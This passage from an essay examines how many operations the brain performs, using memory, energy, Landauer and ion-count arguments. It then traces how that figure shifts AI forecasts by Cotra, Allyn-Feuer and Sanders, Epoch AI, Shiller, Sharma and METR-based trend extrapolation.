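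That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. An RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times per second, but it probably wouldn't have to read all of it. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests to Byrnes that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

He explained the surplus of synapses by pointing out that synapses calculate as well as store information. If 1,000 calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it. Edge detection in the visual cortex is the clearest case of this duplication. A GPU, by contrast, can fetch one edge detector and apply it to the whole image, which removes nearly all the memory traffic.

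The weakest step is the guess about GPT-3. Another commenter thought it came close to assuming the conclusion by taking for granted that a language model from 2022 already stores everything human language ability requires. The commenter who raised the bandwidth problem objected that the amount of information has little to do with the size of an efficient circuit. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but it has to compute with all its weights to find the colour of a single point. A lookup table needs only a few steps, though it takes much more space. On this view, compressing a brain's knowledge into ten gigabytes would increase the arithmetic needed to use it.

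In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Storing those books might take about three gigabytes with good compression, or considerably more, so Byrnes raised his ceiling for the whole brain's stored information to 100 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 could not hold that much in its own memory, and reading 100 gigabytes from that memory would take a tenth of a second.

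Byrnes had also failed to separate the information a brain uses from the capacity it needs. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He guessed that this matters for fewer than 1 per cent of synaptic events, and left his headline probabilities unchanged. But 1 per cent of 10¹⁴ events per second is 10¹². Reading those weights at one byte each would use the card's entire bandwidth, leaving none for writing them back. His case is therefore much stronger for a machine that only applies what it has already learned than for one that keeps learning as people do, and he considers continual learning essential.

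### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

If moving data is the bottleneck, it might be better to measure brains and computers by how fast they move it. AI Impacts chose traversed edges per second (TEPS) for this reason. In the TEPS benchmark, a computer builds a large random network and follows its links outwards from a random starting point until it has reached everything it can. The arithmetic is trivial, so the score depends on how fast the machine finds and passes on information. In November 2014 the highest-scoring computer, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above AI Impacts' lowest estimate for the brain, 1.8 × 10¹³.

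AI Impacts thought the brain's communication was easier to estimate than its computation, because spikes carry most long-distance messages and nobody has to decide how many operations each spike counts as. The unit leaves out whatever happens inside a neuron. The benchmark's network also has only about 32 links per node, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron in the brain, though AI Impacts expected this to make little difference.

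Max H's objection about flexibility also applies to TEPS. AI Impacts acknowledged that a computer with a given TEPS score can represent many different networks, whereas nobody knows how to use a brain that way. The brain sends its messages along the links it has. TEPS is most useful as a lower bound on the traffic in a simulation that follows every connection, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the links are fixed.

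### The energy needed to move a weight

Moving a number usually takes far more energy than calculating with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* estimates the power a GPU would need to read the weights of a brain-sized network from memory. It assumes that moving one bit one nanometre along a wire takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules and that the GPU's memory is about three centimetres from its arithmetic units. Reading 10¹⁵ bits of weights 100 times per second would then take 300 kilowatts. By the same formula, reading one 8-bit weight per synaptic event would take 2.4 kilowatts. The brain runs on about 20 watts, partly because it moves spikes over long distances while its far more numerous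 weights stay in place.

Cannell's formula for wires is doubtful as a physical limit. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that ordinary Ethernet cable carries 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. Counting traffic in both directions, that is 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per metre than the formula gives. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, adds that moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that the wires in chips and the axons in brains do lose energy. That is true, but it makes his limit one of engineering rather than physics.

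Byrnes doubted that energy use matters much to whether such a machine is practical. He calculated that even if a computer used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost about $2 an hour. At the same electricity rate, Cannell's 300 kilowatts would cost $30 an hour.

Much larger power estimates usually come from assuming a large number of operations. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capabilities of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg (2016) calculated in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* that this figure implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the average efficiency of computers then in use, which is more than most estimates for the brain.

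### Bits erased per synaptic event

Energy can also limit how much computation the brain itself performs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary computing erases bits constantly; for example, a machine that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum erases about eight.

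If the brain's 20 watts all went on 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, the sum would be

**20 W ÷ 10¹⁴ events per second = 2 × 10⁻¹³ J per event**

**2 × 10⁻¹³ J ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit ≈ 7 × 10⁷ bits per event**

So a synaptic event can erase at most about 70 million bits, enough for about 8 million 8-bit additions. Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP is far below this limit.

Sandberg divided the whole brain's power use by the Landauer limit and found a maximum of 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. He used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules as the limit at body temperature, which is less than half the correct value. With 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the maximum falls to about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or roughly 8 × 10²⁰ 8-bit additions per second.

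The convolutional networks that imitate single neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells. Landauer's limit is loose, but it still implies that a brain running on 20 watts could not perform that much ordinary arithmetic, even at 8-bit precision. A computer that imitates the brain with these networks might still have to, because the limit applies to the operations a system performs, and simulating that system can take many more. Sandberg seems to have confused the operations a synapse performs with those needed to simulate it when he compared a synapse's share of the energy with the arithmetic in a detailed simulation of it, found them fairly close, and concluded that synapses are efficient computers.

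Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted expected the true number to be far below the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) similarly notes that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use much more energy than the message requires. According to Open Philanthropy's notes from another conversation, Jared Kaplan compared the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still found it a helpful answer to people who think nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

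A better limit would count only the energy used for computation. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of their 2021 paper, Levy and Calvert assigned 3.5 watts to long-distance communication in the cortex and only 0.1 watts to computation. Dividing 0.1 watts by Lennie's 5 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second in the cortex gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per event, which lowers the limit from 70 million bits to about 700,000.

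Levy and Calvert also found that neurons compute about 10⁸ times less efficiently than an ideal device. At that efficiency, 0.1 watts supports about 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second for the whole cortex. Sandberg reached a similar number, 10¹¹ bits per second for the brain, using a simple model in which a network loses about one bit of information each time a neuron fires. Both figures are close to a count of spikes and well below a count of synaptic events. But they measure the information in neurons' output, and a cell may have to add up thousands of inputs to produce one bit.

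None of these limits depends on who chose the inputs. Erasing a bit releases the same minimum heat in a fixed circuit as in a programmable one, so we can use thermodynamics to cap the number of operations but not to determine whether they are freeform.

### One multiplication or thousands

Cannell used physics to argue for a specific number of operations per event. A synapse responds by letting charged atoms through a membrane, and the number that cross varies at random. The more of them take part, the smaller the random variation is compared with the total, and the more finely the response can represent a value. At the low voltages in the brain, the formula in *Brain Efficiency* comes to roughly

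**bits of precision ≈ ½ × log₂(number of charge carriers)**

Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many charge carriers. Eight bits take about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. He reports that about as many ions cross the membrane in a typical transmission, and infers that a synaptic event is equivalent to one 8-bit analog multiplication, or at most a handful of operations. Thousands of such multiplications would take hundreds of millions of carriers.

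Levy and Calvert's energy budget is also large enough for one multiplication per event. It works out to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per event, twice Cannell's minimum of about 10⁻¹⁵ joules for a multiplication.

But the argument assumes that the computation is analog. According to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in theory take less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog one. Cannell replied that a conventional device needs about one electronvolt to switch a bit reliably, and that a multiplier contains many devices and a lot of wire. A digital multiplier with Sarpeshkar's 3,000 transistors would use at least 3,000 electronvolts, so in practice the two methods use similar amounts of energy. Reaching the 0.32 figure requires a machine that recovers most of the energy in each bit before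 erasing it, which neither brains nor ordinary chips do. Cannell agreed that he should describe his limits as applying to conventional computers.

The assumption of 8-bit precision is a bigger problem. Measurements suggest about five bits per synapse, which by the formula takes only about 1,000 carriers. The 100,000 ions that cross in one event would be enough for around 100 multiplications at that precision, which matches Carlsmith's upper limit. Counting ions also leaves out the molecules inside the synapse, which may do some computing too. So the carrier count makes thousands of precise multiplications per event implausible, but we can't tell from it whether a synapse does one multiplication or a hundred less precise ones. We also can't tell whether a synapse multiplies at all, since the number of ions would limit the precision of an addition in the same way.

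## What the choice does to forecasts

Assigning 100 FLOP to each synaptic event instead of one multiplies the estimated computing power needed to match a brain by 100. An estimate of how many brains the world's computers could replace then falls to a hundredth of its previous value. The predicted date when computers will reach that level moves back by only a few years, because computing power grows exponentially.

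### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on an estimate of the brain's computing power is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, says in a guide to the report that the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress.

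Nobody knew how much training would be enough, so Cotra used several guesses from biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, matching a brain for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, takes 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about 300 lifetimes. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same runs are enough for about three lifetimes, and at 10²¹ FLOP/s, for less than a thousandth of one. Another anchor adds up the computation in all the animals that ever lived. Nearly all of it took place in tiny worms, so the estimate for the human brain hardly affects the total.

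Cotra gave most weight to anchors that assume a transformative model runs on roughly as much computation as a brain. The central figure for the model was 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times the central figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. The training requirement is then

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples**

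The middle term depends on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, and Cotra tried values from seconds to years. Suppose it is 1,000 seconds and the model needs 10¹² examples, so training takes 10³¹ FLOP. If the brain figure rises from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, each subjective second takes 100 times as much computation, and the total becomes 10³³. But a model that computes more per second usually has more weights, and larger models need more examples. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, the total becomes 10³⁵. Cotra assumed somewhat slower growth, so a 100-fold error in the brain figure produces an error of between 100-fold and 10,000-fold in the training estimate.

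The factor of ten between brain and model is also uncertain. *Open Thread 422*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, highlights an objection by a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. According to Schneider-Joseph, these comparisons suggested that a machine would be about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. He argues that most of them would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are poor evidence about machine learning in 2020. This uncertainty is about as large as the disagreement over how many FLOP to assign to a synaptic event.

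### A larger error somewhere else

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which gave a date of 2043. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

Alexander blames the growth rate rather than the brain figure, citing a 2025 review by John Crox that compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasters expected effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but algorithms improved about threefold a year, whereas Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition,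 in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because the study covered a narrow task with a clear benchmark, and noted that algorithmic progress had received the least thought of any part of the model.

According to Alexander, the computing power of 2020 fell short of the requirement by about twelve powers of ten. The table compares the time needed to close that gap with the delay caused by an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power, assuming steady growth.

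| | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| Delay if the training estimate is 100 times too low | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Delay if it is 10,000 times too low | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |

Using the wrong growth rate moves the date by about ten years. A hundredfold error in the brain figure moves it less, even when that error counts almost twice. With a 2020 start, the first row gives dates around 2042 and 2032, close to Davidson's 2043 and to the 2030 that Crox got by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

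Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed part of the problem earlier. Cotra's model was too confident because it used single values instead of ranges for important variables such as algorithmic efficiency. The brain figure did have a range, so Cotra handled the uncertainty about neurons much more carefully than the uncertainty about software, even though the software uncertainty turned out to matter more.

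Alexander thinks the anchors themselves have held up well, because they fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go. That is weak support for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because overestimating the training requirement and underestimating algorithmic progress both make the forecast date too late, and the date alone can't show which mistake was made.

### Less than 1 per cent by 2043

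Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their 2023 forecast for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten events required for AGI by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The table combines the last five events.

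| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation, AI-caused delays, war, pandemics and depression don't derail it | 38% |
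| **All of them** | **0.4%** |

The third step uses the brain figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and an H100's at about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, so replacing one brain takes 100,000 to a million H100s. The next table is based on a rental price of $2.50 an hour per H100. Its second row adjusts their estimate by leaving out the factor for silent neurons and using the Branch-ELM's factor of 6 for complexity.

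| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | H100s needed | Cost per hour | Improvement needed to reach $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.50 | None |
| 6 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 to 60 | $15 to $150 | None, or up to 6-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | $250,000 | 10,000-fold |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | $2.5 million | 100,000-fold |

At Carlsmith's central figure, the arithmetic was already cheap enough in 2023, so the third step should have a probability near 100 per cent instead of 16. That change alone raises the final forecast from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent. The fifth step also depends on how many chips each AGI needs, and setting both steps to 100 per cent gives 5.4 per cent. The "<1%" in the paper's title therefore depends on the high brain figure, but the forecast would still be very low with a lower one. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the other eight steps.

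Paul Christiano criticised both the brain figure and the multiplication. He argued that if the figure were a good guide to what machines need, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet programs already matched people on a range of perceptual tasks. Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer did not think a machine had to simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already far better than people at some things. Christiano then asked what supported their estimate, since it used the computation needed to imitate a neuron's behaviour. The estimate's basis seems to be the weakest point of the forecast. Language models that write and correct software can run on about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, at least 25 million times less than the brain figure. A guide that is so far off for so much valuable work seems unlikely to be right for the rest.

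Christiano also checked the figure against Landauer's limit. If each 16-bit operation erases 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second need at least 5 watts and 10²¹ need about 50, more than twice what the brain uses. Sanders objected that a multiplication doesn't have to erase anything, because a machine that keeps the product and one of the two inputs can recover the other. That is true in principle, but there is no evidence that brains avoid erasure this way.

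The objection to multiplying the probabilities would apply whatever the estimate of the brain's computing power. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average. Very efficient software could make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI could make do with mediocre robots. Sanders pointed out that the probabilities were conditional, so each already took account of success at the earlier steps. Christiano replied that this doesn't help if failure at one step only makes the goal harder to reach. A war over Taiwan, for example, would delay AGI without making it impossible. Sanders said the estimate was of the chance of a delay beyond 2043, not the chance of a war.

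### Brain-equivalents in the world's AI chips

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The total must be much higher now, since Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes AI chips designed by Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 15 million H100s provide 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Dividing that total by the estimate for one brain gives the number of brain-equivalents.

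Errors in the figure can also be converted into time:

**delay in years = log(size of the error) ÷ log(yearly growth)**

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the installed total will eventually grow at about the same rate. A tenfold error then shifts a forecast date by 2.5 years, a hundredfold error by five years and a millionfold error by 15. The last column of the table shows when the installed total, growing at this rate from its January level, would reach one brain-equivalent for each of 8.1 billion people.

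| Assumed FLOP/s for one brain | Brain-equivalents in January 2026 | One per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.5 billion | late 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 15 million | late 2032 |
| 10¹⁷ | 150,000 | late 2037 |
| 10²¹ | 15 | late 2047 |

Depending on what counts as an operation, the same chips are equivalent to the brains of everyone in India or of a small group of people. Within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the number of equivalent brains varies by a factor of 10,000, while the forecast date varies by ten years. At Max H's figure of less than 0.008 FLOP/s for a person doing arithmetic, the chips would be equivalent to more than 10²⁴ brains, which is not a useful number for planning.

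The dates become less reliable the further they are from the present. Growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, and if it slowed to twofold, a 100-fold increase would take 6.6 years instead of five. The date in the last row is also calculated without considering energy use. Sharma assumes that chips perform about 10¹² FLOP per joule in real use. At that efficiency, 8.1 billion brains at 10²¹ FLOP/s each would need 400,000 times the world's present energy use, so chips would have to become far more efficient first.

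Memory also limits how many brains the hardware could run. If each H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes of memory, as an H100 does, the January total could hold 1.2 × 10¹⁸ bytes. At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, that is enough for only 12,000 separate brains, regardless of how many FLOP/s a brain needs. Copies that shared their weights would need far less memory.

### Counting digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses an estimate of the brain's computing power to forecast how many AI systems might be candidates for moral concern. It defines a digital mind as a system with several, but not necessarily all, of these outward traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, learning, and general intelligence. Shiller leaves open whether any such system is conscious.

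Shiller forecasts the number of digital minds in two ways. In one, he predicts how many people and companies will want them for each purpose, for example as virtual friends or secretaries. In the other, he predicts how many AI chips there will be, what share of them will run digital minds, and how many minds that share could support, using 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the estimate of the brain's computing power. Combining the two, he expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95 per cent range that spans several powers of ten.

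Only the second method depends on the brain figure, and Shiller thinks demand is more likely than computing power to limit the number of digital minds. A rough check supports this if each mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running 300 million minds at once would then take 3 × 10²³ FLOP/s, or 20 times the January 2026 total. If total chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level by spring 2029. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per mind, the date would be spring 2034, too late to run that many minds in the early 2030s. Both dates assume that every chip runs digital minds, though most will be doing other work, and that every mind runs all the time, though a virtual friend that runs only during conversations needs much less computing power.

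The brain figure probably matters more for Shiller's expected value, the probability-weighted average over all scenarios. Unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of minds, mainly participants in simulations and replacements for office workers, dominate that average. The number of virtual friends depends on how many people want one, but nothing similar limits the number of simulated characters, so the supply of computing power is more likely to limit them.

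Shiller warns that it isn't clear what to count. A single model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and he counts these as a hundred minds because their users would see them that way. Earlier estimates avoided this problem by adding up operations, but those totals still have to be converted into minds. If a mind requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the hundred friends together could count as far less than one.

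### The brain as a unit for civilisations

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation uses about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly the starlight that reaches a planet, while humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. Sharma calculates how much machine computation each level could support:

**brain-equivalents = power × share used for computing × FLOP per joule ÷ FLOP/s per brain**

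At 10¹² FLOP per joule and the central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, humanity's entire energy supply would support 2 billion brain-equivalents. A Type I civilisation that used 1 per cent of its power for computing would have 10 billion, about one for each person. Sharma estimates that the AI hardware in use in 2024 provided 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, which is 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents at the central figure.

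Sharma calls the brain-equivalent "a rough yardstick rather than a claim about minds" and gives it an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten in each direction. That makes the range for 2024 about 18,000 to 11 million brain-equivalents. Sharma later writes that the Earth already supplies tens of millions, which is above this range. That figure matches a different calculation, in which 1 per cent of the world's energy goes to computing, about four times the share that data centres use.

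Two of the paper's conclusions depend on the assumed FLOP/s per brain more than those caveats suggest. Sharma finds that physical capacity doesn't limit machine cognition, since even today's energy supply could support far more cognition than people use. At 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, however, the whole supply would support only 20,000 brain-equivalents, and energy would be a severe limit. Sharma also finds the brain roughly 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than present AI hardware, by dividing 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 20 watts. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain would perform 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, half as many as the chips. So the usual claim that brains are far more efficient than computers depends on how many operations one assigns to a synaptic event, unless it is based on comparing the energy each needs to do the same task.

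The totals in FLOP/s don't have this problem. Sharma's estimate that humanity's energy could support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s doesn't depend on anything we know about neurons.

### Forecasts from measured performance

The evaluation group METR gives AI systems tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can usually complete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that in early 2026 time horizons were hours long and approaching a day. A forecaster can extend that trend without knowing anything about synapses, because time horizons are measured in human working time.

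The forecaster still has to decide what horizon would be enough. A team at the AI Futures Project guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months, though Alexander cautions that METR's measurements don't translate perfectly into real work. If horizons start at one working day and double every six months, they reach 20 working days after about 26 months and 60 after about 35. Tripling the threshold therefore delays the forecast by nine or ten months, while changing the brain figure from 10¹³ to 10²¹ FLOP/s doesn't affect it.

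The two kinds of forecast can be combined. Daniel Kokotajlo kept Cotra's method of comparing available computation with required computation, but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the requirement. Errors in that estimate still change the forecast date, but they no longer depend on whether a synaptic event counts as an operation, and forecasters have a chance to correct them with each new generation of models.
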